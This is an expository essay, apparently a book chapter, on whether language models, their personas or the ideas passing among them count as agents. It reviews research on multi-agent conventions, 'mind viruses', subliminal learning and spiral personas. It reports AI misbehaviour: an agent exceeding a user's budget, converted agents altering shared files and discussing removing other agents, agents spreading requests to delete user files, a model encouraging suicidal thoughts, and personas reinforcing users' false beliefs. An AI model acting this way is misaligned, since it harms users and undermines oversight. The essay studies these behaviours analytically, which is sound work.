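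They are right to distinguish training from its product, but the distinction doesn't settle whether the model has goals. Rats are also trained with rewards, yet some press a lever less once the food it delivers is spoiled. A similar test would be to tell the booking model, halfway through its task, that the traveller has broken a leg. If it stops looking for hotels and tries to cancel the flight, its behaviour has changed because the outcome lost its value. Shalizi could reply that the training text contains many cancelled trips, which make cancelling a likely continuation. The model would still have passed the test, and the reply would explain how it came to do so.

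### Whether language does the thinking

Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, distinguishes four versions of the position without saying which is right. Gopnik emphasises that models have no direct contact with the world. They pass on what people learned by experimenting, and children are better at discovering new causes and effects. Interactionists, who follow Sperber, focus more on the audience. People readily detect agents, even where there are none, and expect speech to come from an agent. A traveller who reads that the view "seemed worth" the money will naturally assume that somebody made that judgement.

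The other two versions are structuralism, which is about language as a system, and role play, which is about characters. Farrell later wrote in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* that he had left out humanism, whose supporters oppose the models because they believe the models replace human culture with something alien.

Structuralism comes closest to the claim that language itself does the thinking. Its main defender in Farrell's survey is Leif Weatherby, who argues that the models capture language "as a cultural system, not as intelligence". He wants a theory of meaning that leaves out cognition, at least as people usually understand it. On this view, the river hotel could result from how words such as "nice", "weekend" and "view" appear together in an enormous amount of text, without anyone having wanted it.

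But those words go together just as well when a model keeps to the budget, since English allows "I chose the cheaper hotel" as easily as "I chose the river view". Patterns in language can explain why one sentence is more likely than another, but an explanation of this booking must also include the traveller's request, the prices that day, and how the company trained and instructed the model. Weatherby's argument also applies to people. In Farrell's summary, much of what we think of as human also comes from impersonal systems, so the traveller's own idea of somewhere nice would have the same origin.

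### The character who booked the hotel

The role-play account comes from an article in *Nature* by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Farrell explains it using their example of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a language model doesn't have to choose an object at the start. Each answer reduces the number of objects that would fit, and the model settles on one only at the end.

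Shanahan and his co-authors think something similar happens with characters. The training text lets the model continue as either a careful travel agent or an extravagant one, and what it has already written makes one more likely. If it has praised the river hotel for two paragraphs, booking a hostel would be out of character. Shanahan and his co-authors say that "it is role play all the way down" and deny that there is a true self behind the characters.

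In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that a network first learns from text to simulate many characters. Further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, a user who talks to the model is dealing with something like a character in a story.

If so, stories about people could change the Assistant, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that they can. The researchers trained models on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant's persona, but some of the characters' traits and behaviour still transferred to it. This suggests that a network represents the Assistant and human characters in overlapping ways.

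*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for the persona inside the network. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can measure how far these lie in a direction associated with the Assistant. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, a Llama model drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a safe range reduced the problem. The persona is therefore more than a reader's impression of the text, because researchers can measure it and change the model's behavior by limiting it. This doesn't show that the persona is an agent, since researchers could presumably find a direction for a gloomy writing style too.

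Developers could also design a persona instead of relying on characters that people happened to write about. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes writing a constitution that states what the persona should value. A generator follows it to write short first-person reflections on ordinary documents, and developers add these to the text the network first learns from. Later training attaches the assistant to that persona. If this works, a few developers can influence a persona far more than most of the people whose writing is in the training text, so "culture" seems too vague an answer to the question of who overspent.

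The persona is an odd candidate for a different reason. It resembles a fictional character, and fictional characters can't spend real money, yet the traveller in the Lisbon case lost $340. Similarly, an actor playing a gambler can lose his own savings if he bets them at a real casino. Farrell reports that Shanahan expects the line between role play and authenticity to blur as these systems do more in the world.

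### Whether the network has goals of its own

If the persona is only a role, the network might have its own reasons for playing it. Anthropic's summary of *The persona selection model* leaves open whether training also gives AI systems goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency independent of the characters they simulate. A figure in the full post contrasts two extreme answers. In one, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for purposes nobody understands. In the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant without using it for any purpose of its own. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

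The operating-system view implies that the model overspent because the character it simulates tends to overspend, so a thriftier character should solve the problem. If the network has its own goals, it might overspend whichever character it simulates. Researchers could test this by having one network simulate several characters and comparing how much each spends. If every character overspent, the cause would probably lie outside the characters, but it might be outdated information about hotel prices rather than the network's own goals.

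Asking the model about its goals is less useful. *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote the beginning of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, stopping just before it named its "secret goal", and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote "making paperclips". An AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, so the model was probably repeating a familiar idea. The beginning of the sentence also called for a secret goal, so the model would probably have supplied one whether or not it had any.

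Network and persona may also be harder to separate than the picture of a monster and its mask suggests. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* discusses an experiment in which, on one interpretation, Claude's persona steered a text towards the outcome it preferred even outside the Assistant's turn. Dumas compares this with anecdotes about models without assistant training. In their stories, a character produces a magic book, announces that its contents will affect the rest of the story, and writes in it. The network generates the rest of the story from text that includes those words, so they do affect what happens. Similarly, a booking assistant could influence its later choices by noting early on that "this client cares more about comfort than price" and then relying on the note.

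A comment on *The persona selection model* suggests two ways that training a model to complete tasks could change its persona. The model might come to interpret "honest" more loosely so that honesty interfered less with its work, or it might start to pursue a useful sub-goal for its own sake. For example, a model rewarded for every completed booking might keep describing itself as careful with money while becoming less so. The comment gives no evidence that this happens. If it did, the goal would come from the rewards rather than from the culture in the training text or the original character.

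### A body and something to lose

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) deny that either the network or its persona could be an agent. They belong to the enactive tradition in cognitive science, in which agency begins with a living body that has to keep acting to stay alive. Each action creates new needs, as exertion makes an animal hungry. They think conversation works in a similar way, because a remark can ease one tension between people and create another. They therefore argue that a speaker needs a body, a part in some shared activity and something to lose, and that language models have none of these.

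Birhane and McGann's best example is the way people evade automatic filters on social media. Users who fear that a platform will hide posts about death write "unalive" for "dead". They invent such words because they urgently want to keep talking about the subject, and others understand because they are in the same situation. Birhane and McGann thought a model might swap words if prompted, but was unlikely to do so spontaneously. They argued that if models felt any such pressure, we would already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. The writer Adele Lopez has since claimed that some AI personas do something close to this.

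The booking model risks nothing by guessing whether the limit is firm. A human travel agent who spent $340 too much would risk angering the client and perhaps losing her job, so she would probably ask first. Birhane and McGann cite a finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds on average.

This is a strong argument against holding the model answerable, because the model loses nothing by apologizing and the traveller has no obvious way to punish it. It is a weaker argument about goal-directed action, because the need to stay alive may explain why animals have goals without showing that nothing else could have them. Birhane and McGann define agency as something only living systems have, so anyone who accepts their definition will exclude the booking model before looking at what it does. Ahearn's definition similarly includes society from the start.

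Some of their other points are outdated. They compared talking to a model with playing a video game that generates new scenery wherever the player goes, and concluded that the user has to enter the model's world because the model can't enter the user's. That conclusion doesn't hold for a model that can charge a credit card, since it acts in the user's world.

### What long tasks show

Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models are no more intelligent agents than library catalogues are. Unlike catalogues, however, AI systems now carry out long tasks in which they have to try another approach when one fails. The research organisation METR measures this ability with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Horizons have grown quickly, but the time the model itself spends working may be very different. Most of the tasks also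 involve software, where results are easier to check than in tasks such as choosing a nice hotel.

Success at long tasks could be evidence of agency, because it may mean that a system is checking its progress and changing course. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1 percent risk of a mistake that will ruin the task unless corrected. A system that never corrects itself will finish about 37 percent of the time, while one that repairs nine out of ten mistakes will finish about 90 percent of the time. But a system that corrects nothing would do equally well if it made only a tenth as many mistakes, so success alone doesn't show which kind of system it is. Researchers would learn more by changing the conditions partway through, such as closing an airport while the model is planning a trip, and watching how it responds.

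Even if the model finds another route, defenders of the cultural-technology view can reasonably answer that flexible behaviour on a large scale does not prove that the whole system is an agent. Markets also complete long, complicated tasks. They bring coffee to a city every day, and after a bad harvest they bring it from somewhere else, yet few people think the market has a goal.

However, a market adjusts because the people in it do, as when an importer sees the price rise and calls a different grower. Without buyers and sellers making such decisions, the market would stop. The people who wrote about Lisbon made no decision about this booking, and once the traveller has sent the request, the model will look for the second airport even if no one at the travel company is working. So at the lowest grade of agency, the network running with its software is a better candidate than the culture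 it learned from.

### Why learning from culture does not settle the matter

Farrell and colleagues emphasise how much large models depend on other people, including everyone whose writing is in the training text and the tens of thousands of workers who rate the models' answers. They are right, but this doesn't show that a model lacks agency, any more than learning from a teacher shows that a swimmer can't swim. If Vygotsky was right, the traveller's self-control also came from other people, so if depending on others ruled out the model as an agent, it would rule out the traveller too.

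The best reply is that the argument does not depend on where the model's abilities came from. Farrell and colleagues argue that people, unlike the model, test what they have learned against the world, revise it and form new goals, and that culture would have little worth passing on if nobody did. The booking model's network is the same after the trip as before it. Developers update the largest models only at long intervals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay. A human travel agent would remember the traveller's complaint, but it will not affect the model's next booking unless the company's software keeps a record.

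This reply makes the dispute about what models can do, so new evidence could count against the reply. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It found entirely new moves and played better as its developers removed human input. A machine can therefore learn from the results of its own actions, at least in a game whose rules and goal people have fixed. A language model that keeps records of what it tried and what happened could also learn this way to some extent, without any change to its network.

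Forming new goals is a harder requirement. The model did not have the goal of arranging a weekend in Lisbon until the traveller asked for one. A human travel agent may not care about Lisbon either, but she wants to be paid, and she could decide to leave the travel business. If AI systems only ever have the final goals that users and developers give them, Farrell and colleagues will have identified a real difference between models and people. But that difference concerns who chooses the goal, and a system can still act on a goal it did not choose, for example by looking for a second airport.

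## Experiments with groups of interacting language models

The travel assistant got its goal from a traveller, but language models that interact only with one another can come to agree on something that no user asked for and no experimenter chose. Researchers call each member of such a group an "agent", meaning a copy of a model that has its own memory and takes its own turns. This use of the word does not settle whether the copy acts for goals.

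### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had models play the naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people form conventions. A typical group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent saw a record of its last five rounds. The instructions described a game with one other player and did not mention a group or any reward for agreement across it.

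The groups still agreed on a letter. When they had ten letters to choose from, most early rounds failed and several letters were about equally popular, but then one quickly became dominant. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no record to consult picks M 50.8 percent of the time, which is close enough to half that the difference could be chance. If two such agents pick different letters, each loses 50 points. In its next round, the agent that played Q switches to M 95 percent of the time, and the agent that played M switches to Q more than 99 percent of the time. If the two met again at once, they would almost certainly swap letters and fail again, but each will probably meet a different partner. An agent whose letter matched its partner's nearly always keeps it. As the agents' records fill up, the more popular letter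 appears in more of their successful rounds, so they choose it more often.

### A preference that no agent starts with

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, although the two letters earn the same points and each should win about half the time. These agents had a slight initial lean towards M, which is enough to decide the outcome in the standard mathematical model of the game. But such a lean can't explain why all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents also settled on M, because those agents had picked M slightly less than half the time in their first round.

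Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M to how agents react to their past rounds. A Llama 3.1 agent that failed twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, picks M next 55 percent of the time. If agents treated the two letters alike, one with the same history but the letters swapped would pick Q 55 percent of the time. Instead, it picks M 85 percent of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, the average chance of picking M in the third round is 56 percent. After that, M appears in more successful rounds than Q, and its lead grows. A version of the model without assistant training also reacted unevenly to a pair of random labels, so the effect doesn't depend on that training.

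Each agent is disposed to treat the two letters differently after certain histories, although other players must supply those histories, so it is slightly misleading to say that the group has a preference its members lack. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible record. They then ran the game using these probabilities instead of the models, and the results closely matched. An individualist can accept this result, because the group's behaviour follows from how single agents respond. But someone who tested a single agent only before it had interacted with others would have missed the preference.

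Interaction can reverse a preference. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" favours "straight", but groups of six or more settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of four different models behaved almost identically, yet groups of agents from two of the models settled on "her", and groups from the other two settled on "his". Group size also affects the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 percent of the time in the smallest groups that Flint and colleagues plotted and every time in the largest. In small groups, a few chance matches can decide the outcome, an effect that averages out as groups grow.

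### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its letter. They started with groups in which every agent had seen only one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other letter.

| Model | Groups that had settled on M, out of 40 | Group size in this test | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
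|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 24 | 5 | 5 |

In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about a quarter was enough to change the group's convention. The share needed varied far more among the models. A single committed agent could turn 48 Llama 3 agents from Q to M, while replacing M among Llama 2 agents took a committed two thirds of the group. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents. Claude groups resisted equally in both directions, which is unsurprising, since their preference for M may be due to chance. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as their 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

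The committed agents changed what the other agents did, but they would fail the test for goal-directed action because they kept playing the same letter whether or not it earned anything.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may only have repeated what they had read, since their training text includes research on games like this one. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly stated that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that play would converge.

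Flint Ashery and colleagues argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models' answers were wrong about what would converge. Every model tested answered as if it were playing against one opponent. If agents had rigidly kept the first letter that worked, as those answers recommended, different pairs would have become stuck on different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent that was simply applying the known best move would also not have abandoned an established letter when a few others kept playing a different one.

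The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because nothing in the research literature would lead 24 copies of Llama 3 to prefer M to Q. It is less convincing about how the agents play, because a model could easily have learned from human writing to repeat a choice that succeeded and switch after one that failed, and the group could not have agreed without habits of this kind. Barrie and Törnberg point out that people are similar, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. The agents probably learned how to play from human culture, but they came to agree on M by interacting with one another.

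### Groups that hold a view their members lean against

In the naming game, agents are rewarded for matching. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offered no reward. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group of 50, told it what all the others supported, and asked which of two opinions it supported itself. The agents kept no memory of earlier turns. For nearly all of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the chance that an agent would choose opinion A:

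*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

Here *m* is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A. The number β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the agent's own lean towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only 8 percent of the time, so support for B grows and settles at about 94 percent, even though the members lean toward A. If *h* were 0.4, an agent facing the same majority would choose A 17 percent of the time. That is more than the 10 percent who already support A, so the group would gradually switch to A.

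Whether a group could get stuck in this way depended on the model and the subject. Groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3, about 60 percent with Gemini, and 30 percent with ChatGPT. On a question about gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed answer to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The 50 switched to the opposite view and kept it after the 35 were removed. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

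De Marzo and colleagues say that the group remembers what its members have forgotten. The phrase is apt, and the mechanism is simple. Each agent reads a list of the others' current opinions, which still reflect what happened earlier. This supports Durkheim's view that a group can have stable features that can't be found by examining its members one at a time. It doesn't make the group an agent, since physicists use the same formula for magnets, and a piece of iron can also stay magnetised after the magnet that magnetised it is removed.

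### A belief with a drive to spread it

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that, unlike the letter M, encourage agents to pass them on. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to transmit it to others, which makes it a replicator in Dawkins's sense.

In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one agent a belief and a strong drive to spread it, but let it only send messages. The beliefs included two fairly harmless ones, concern for the welfare of AI systems and a love of whales, and two harmful ones, that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people. The researchers had tried many versions of each belief and kept those that spread best.

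The researchers used the agents' memory files to determine which agents had adopted a belief. At the end of a session, the software warned each agent that it was about to lose its conversation and gave it a last chance to write down what was important. Another model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the belief, counted as adoption. This standard is strict but indirect, since an agent that has spent an hour receiving messages about whales might write about them simply because they were the main thing that happened.

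The agents' actions are better evidence. In one session, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents turned from their coding tasks to a project on whale communication, and planned to contact whale researchers although they had no e-mail. Some Gemini 3 Flash agents that adopted the belief in AI dominance abandoned their work, altered shared files so the message would persist, and discussed removing agents that had not joined them. Seriously harmful actions were rare. These agents at least behaved as though they had a new goal. Researchers could test this further by making the whale project fail and seeing whether the agents tried another way to help whales.

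The harmless beliefs spread among most of the models. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, who could reach the rest, few of the others adopted any belief. Much of the spread in fully connected groups therefore came from one persistent agent rather than from converts persuading others.

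### A chain of brief meetings

The second setting tested whether agents that adopted the idea would spread it to others. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, after which they kept their files but not the conversation. Agents that had adopted the idea then met new agents, for up to ten meetings in a row.

The idea spreads when each agent carrying it convinces more than one other on average. How often carriers succeeded depended on where they had saved the idea. Agents that put it in the file of standing instructions, which the software shows them whenever they start, passed it on in 55 percent of their meetings, so meeting two others would be enough. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17 percent and would have to meet about six. In most of the meetings where they failed to pass it on, they never mentioned it.

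Many beliefs changed as agents passed them on. In one chain, a message about the importance of American technology became a remark about depending on a certain type of computer. In another, the idea of AI rights disappeared, leaving only a custom of treating the next mind as real. Agents adopted and passed on these weakened versions about as readily as the originals. Part of the change came from new beliefs blending with the agents' existing instructions to be helpful. The beliefs that lasted tended to be copied word for word, like chain letters. Perhaps the agents were mostly passing on the habit of spreading beliefs, along with whatever content remained.

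Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages containing requests, which ranged from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. More advanced models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even the agent that started with the message in its instructions refused to spread it and warned its partner. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted the belief in AI dominance, was about as susceptible to these messages as Claude Haiku 4.5.

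Agents adopted the messages most easily when they had no instructions about who they were. Those with coding tasks spread the messages less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot. Agents that thought they were on a social network were more suspicious of what they read.

A short warning about ideas that spread themselves protected agents almost completely. A later search tested more than 150 new versions of the message against warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and none got past the first meeting. Often, the warned agent persuaded its partner to delete the message. The warning might not protect against an idea that spreads more subtly, since the search mostly produced messages that openly asked agents to pass them on.

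The conditions in both settings favoured spreading. The agents in the chain had little else to do, and the software connected them to a partner at the start. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of a social network, messages that spread only through posts died out. They also found no clear case of sustained spread between agents on Moltbook, a real network for AI agents.

### The viral persona

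The successful messages were strangely similar in style. Even on subjects as different as whales and world domination, they tended to dwell on consciousness, memory and survival, and to use words such as "resonance", "echo" and "node". Papadopoulos and colleagues call this the "viral persona".

This style was mostly there before selection began, so selection for messages that spread better does not explain most of it. The researchers asked the model that had written the candidates for a fresh set and did not select among them. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96 percent of the fresh messages and 99 percent of the selected ones. The language of resonance was slightly more common in the fresh messages, at 29 percent against 22. Other models also produced the style when asked for a self-spreading idea, though Llama 3.3 was a notable exception.

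This favours Sperber's explanation over Dawkins's. The messages looked alike mainly because models tend to use this style when writing about spreading ideas, not because the style had outcompeted others.

The style may still help a little. When the researchers rewrote messages without it, the harmful ones in particular spread less well on average, though some rewritten messages still spread well. They also found a direction in two models' internal activations that corresponded to the style, and pushing the models in that direction made them contact other agents more often. But the texts used to find the direction may also have differed in how strongly they urged agents to spread a belief, which could by itself explain the result.

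### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An agent can refuse a mind virus because it can read the request in the message. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can also pass between models through data that does not mention it. They made a model fond of owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any list that contained anything else. When they trained another copy of the original model on the remaining lists, it named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

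This worked only when the two models shared the same or nearly the same base model. Training changes the numbers inside a network, called its parameters. If two networks start with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to make it more like the other in general, including in its preference for certain animals. This doesn't happen to a network that started with different parameters, because the pattern in the lists doesn't correspond to the same traits in that network. There is likewise little reason to expect number lists from a model that prefers owls to affect people, whose brains are not copies of any model.

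The student never receives an idea about owls that it could accept or reject, so even if it were warned, it would have nothing to recognise. Any reason it gave for liking owls would be invented. This is a problem for the second grade of agency, in which one can report what one is acting on, but not for the first, because a model that came to prefer owls in this way could still pursue the preference flexibly, as a person can pursue a taste without knowing where it came from.

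Papadopoulos and colleagues mention a related experiment by Moritz Weckbecker and others, in which harmless-looking conversations containing carefully chosen text shifted agents' preferences among animals. This suggests some influence of this kind may not require training, although the experimenters chose the text there too.

### Copying a model and copying an idea

When an agent adopts a mind virus, its files change but the network that reads them does not, so deleting the text removes the idea. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, instead considered copying the network itself, and asked whether language models could reproduce in a way that would let them evolve. For models to evolve, offspring must sometimes differ from their parents, pass on the differences, and have different numbers of offspring because of them. Copying a model's file exactly is not enough, because it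 produces no variation for selection to act on.

Hintze therefore worked with tiny models that only write out a short program. Running the program trains a new model, which learns to write out the program in turn. Mistakes in the writing serve as mutations. Hintze had Claude Opus 5.5 write the first program, which was 1,791 characters long.

He followed one line for three generations and took 20 offspring programs from each parent. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. If mistakes were independent, that would be about one wrong character in 5,400, which is far more accurate than retelling a story usually is. None of the 17 altered programs produced a working model. In one, a mistake changed a file name, so the environment could not find the offspring.

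To see whether harmless mutations would be inherited, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments to the program, which the computer copies but does not run. In one offspring, the word "ever" became "evs." and the program still worked. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. These models can therefore reproduce with heritable variation. Hintze also reports that selection improved them. According to Hintze, copying a large model by having it teach its offspring is not technically or economically feasible at present. When a small ready-made language model taught an offspring, the offspring received an almost exact copy of the program but only part of the parent's knowledge.

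These experiments show that reproduction and agency can occur separately. Hintze's models can evolve, but when a bug in the program left one without offspring, it did not detect the failure or try again. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent does not reproduce and refuses to pass on a mind virus, but it can work through a list of tasks and change its approach when one fails.

### Designers and hosts

The experimenters designed the mind viruses to spread, whereas customs usually have no designer. They told the first agent to spread the beliefs and kept the versions that spread best. The goal behind the whale messages was therefore the experimenters', so the case fails one of the tests for a parasitic idea, that nobody planned the result.

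But the designers did not control whether the message spread. The same message could take over a group of agents running one model and fail to spread among agents running another, and a paragraph of warning could stop it almost completely. In the growth model from the discussion of memes, this means that *h*, the rate of conversion, depends on the host as much as on the idea. The warned agents refused messages because of what the messages asked them to do, which is different from immunity to a disease. A defender of the meme view can reply that hosts vary in any disease, since some people catch a cold and others don't, but that comparison fails here for the same reason it failed for the critics of the witch trials.

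In one transcript, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent learns that others have been keeping a pointless advertisement alive across memory wipes, and it appears to weigh its reasons before joining them. It says that the advertisement doesn't interest it but the idea of building a tradition does, asks to see the full text, and adds that it will withdraw if it has to deceive anyone outside. The agent may only have been producing what a thoughtful person would say. Still, other agents of the same model stopped spreading such messages when they had a warning, as one would expect if the content of what they read affected what they did.

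Developers presumably trained these dispositions into the models, and the ideas depended on the dispositions to spread. This weakens the claim that ideas are the real agents.

### What an unaided idea would look like

The naming game comes closest to showing something that arose without a designer, since nobody wanted the agents to settle on M. But the experimenters supplied the letters and rewarded agents for matching, and a preference for M gives agents no reason to recruit others. The mind viruses did lead agents to recruit others, but the experimenters created the viruses. An idea that arose and spread unaided would have to appear while agents were doing something else, without instructions to invent or promote anything. Agents that adopted it would have to pass it to others that had no contact with its source, and keep spreading it after the source stopped promoting it.

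Researchers would also have to rule out independent invention. Copies of one model tend to produce similar text, so an idea could appear in a hundred conversations without passing between any of them. Researchers could check for this by comparing agents in contact with similar agents kept apart. If 45 percent of the connected agents and 30 percent of the isolated ones expressed an idea, contact would account for only about 15 percentage points. This comparison is especially important for the viral persona, because most models write about resonance and echoes when asked for a self-spreading idea. A group of different models would provide a stronger test, since if only copies of one model take up an idea, that model's tendencies may explain why it spread.

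## Observations of AI personas and agent communities in public use

The researchers who studied mind viruses wrote the ideas themselves and kept the ones that spread best. Some observers believe similar ideas have appeared in public without anyone planting them. They point to ChatGPT users who began posting on behalf of mystical AI personas in 2025, and to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People took part at almost every step in both cases, so it is hard to tell who or what started the behaviour.

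### The spiral personas

By the summer of 2025, people were widely discussing "LLM-induced psychosis", in which heavy chatbot users lost touch with reality. Adele Lopez wanted to know what the chatbots were doing in these cases. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published that September, she went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the search.

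She found that psychosis was the exception. More often, a user came to believe that a particular AI character had "awakened" and started posting on its behalf. These characters had so much in common, including an obsession with spirals, that she gave them a single name, spiral personas. She thinks some were harmless but most reinforced false beliefs.

Lopez describes a typical case month by month. In April 2025, someone with an ordinary Reddit account reports that an AI has awakened. In May, the user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience and posts a long manifesto the AI wrote. The two now call themselves a "dyad", and the user stops posting about earlier interests. In June, they begin a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a set of prompts for awakening other AIs. By July, the AI writes almost everything the account posts, and sometimes two personas hold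 long conversations while their users copy the messages back and forth.

This sequence is a composite, since Lopez says that the timing varied a great deal and that she arranged some of the stages to make a clearer story. She is more definite about when the cases began, having found almost none before January 2025, a few over the next months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, so the model's release can't explain the timing. She suspects that an update on March 27 started the increase. Users also credited an April 10 update that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but it came slightly too late to have started the increase.

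Lopez was looking for accounts of this kind, so her search can't show how common they were. In a separate calculation, she assumed that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users. If only one in 100,000 developed a spiral persona and posted about it, there would be 1,900 accounts to find. She also had no comparison group. She thought heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism predicted who was affected, but they may just be common among people who write about AI sentience on Reddit. Her search would also miss people who kept their personas private.

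### Seeds and spores

The users shared two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in a model that isn't showing one. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and got a spiral persona about half the time. A "spore" is a file that describes a particular persona so that its user can revive it in a new chat or on another company's model. Some users also published manifestos, hoping developers would train later models on them.

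Seeds and spores look like good candidates for replicators, because people copy them and their wording presumably affects how often they work. But in at least one case a person thought of making the file. A commenter on Lopez's post described their own episode, which lasted from April to late June. The commenter had heard that people were causing AIs to develop personas and wanted to study it. After passing transcripts between several models, the commenter told the AI to condense itself into a "personality sigil", because this would take up less space than a full transcript. The sigil then produced the same persona in ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, although models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character.

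Some personas also exchanged messages made of emoji and alchemical symbols. Lopez showed one of these messages to several models, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Several said it was about freeing the mind and the importance of connection. Kimi K2 read it as advice about writing down ideas before they fade, and Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything. Lopez concluded that the symbols carry some meaning, but not very accurately. Sperber would add that much of the meaning probably came from the models that read the message, since they could fill in what mystical messages usually say.

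### Whether the persona is the agent

Lopez believes that the persona is the agent and that the network only runs it. Her main reason is that users could move a persona from one company's model to another, often at the AI's own suggestion, and the persona would carry on as before. She also noticed that personas wrote about the end of a chat as something like death. Many used the word "ache," which she took to refer to their lack of continuity between chats.

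A persona's ability to move between models is weak evidence that it is an agent, since a fictional character like Hamlet can also move between actors without deciding anything. Better evidence would be a persona changing its approach when something stopped working. Lopez describes a possible example. When moderators removed the personas' posts from ordinary forums, the user-persona pairs often founded their own forums, though the user could have been the one who decided to do this. Lopez thinks the personas directed the projects, because most of these users didn't seem the type to start one. However, she mostly saw what the pairs published and had only a few of the conversations behind it. In those, the user had often begun with a seed prompt.

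Lopez also reports that some users were upset when other people posted the same insights they had reached with their own AI, and assumed that someone had stolen them. She takes this as evidence that the themes arose independently in most cases. If she is right, the comparison with an infection is weaker, because the users got the themes from GPT-4o rather than from one another.

Other evidence also suggests that the themes come from the models. John David Pressman, another commenter, had kept samples of earlier models describing their own workings in similar language. In one he posted in September 2023, a Llama 2 model breaks off a story to describe what generating text is like. He and his friends had repeatedly found the same themes, including voids, webs and recursion, in models without assistant training. He thinks the models use them as stock phrases, some of which resemble internet horror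 fiction. This fits the "viral persona" in the experiments on mind viruses.

One commenter compared seeds to prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. Similarly, a seed might only trigger behavior the model was already disposed to. Researchers could check this by giving the same seed to different models and different seeds to the same model. If the persona changed with the model but hardly at all with the seed, that would suggest the seed triggers the persona without specifying much of it.

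### Douglas on what is spreading

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas accepts the comparison with parasites but argues that the parasite is a pattern of information that spreads and can exist in both people and models, rather than the persona itself. He compares this pattern to a virus because it can't move or act without a host, and he considers the persona one of its symptoms.

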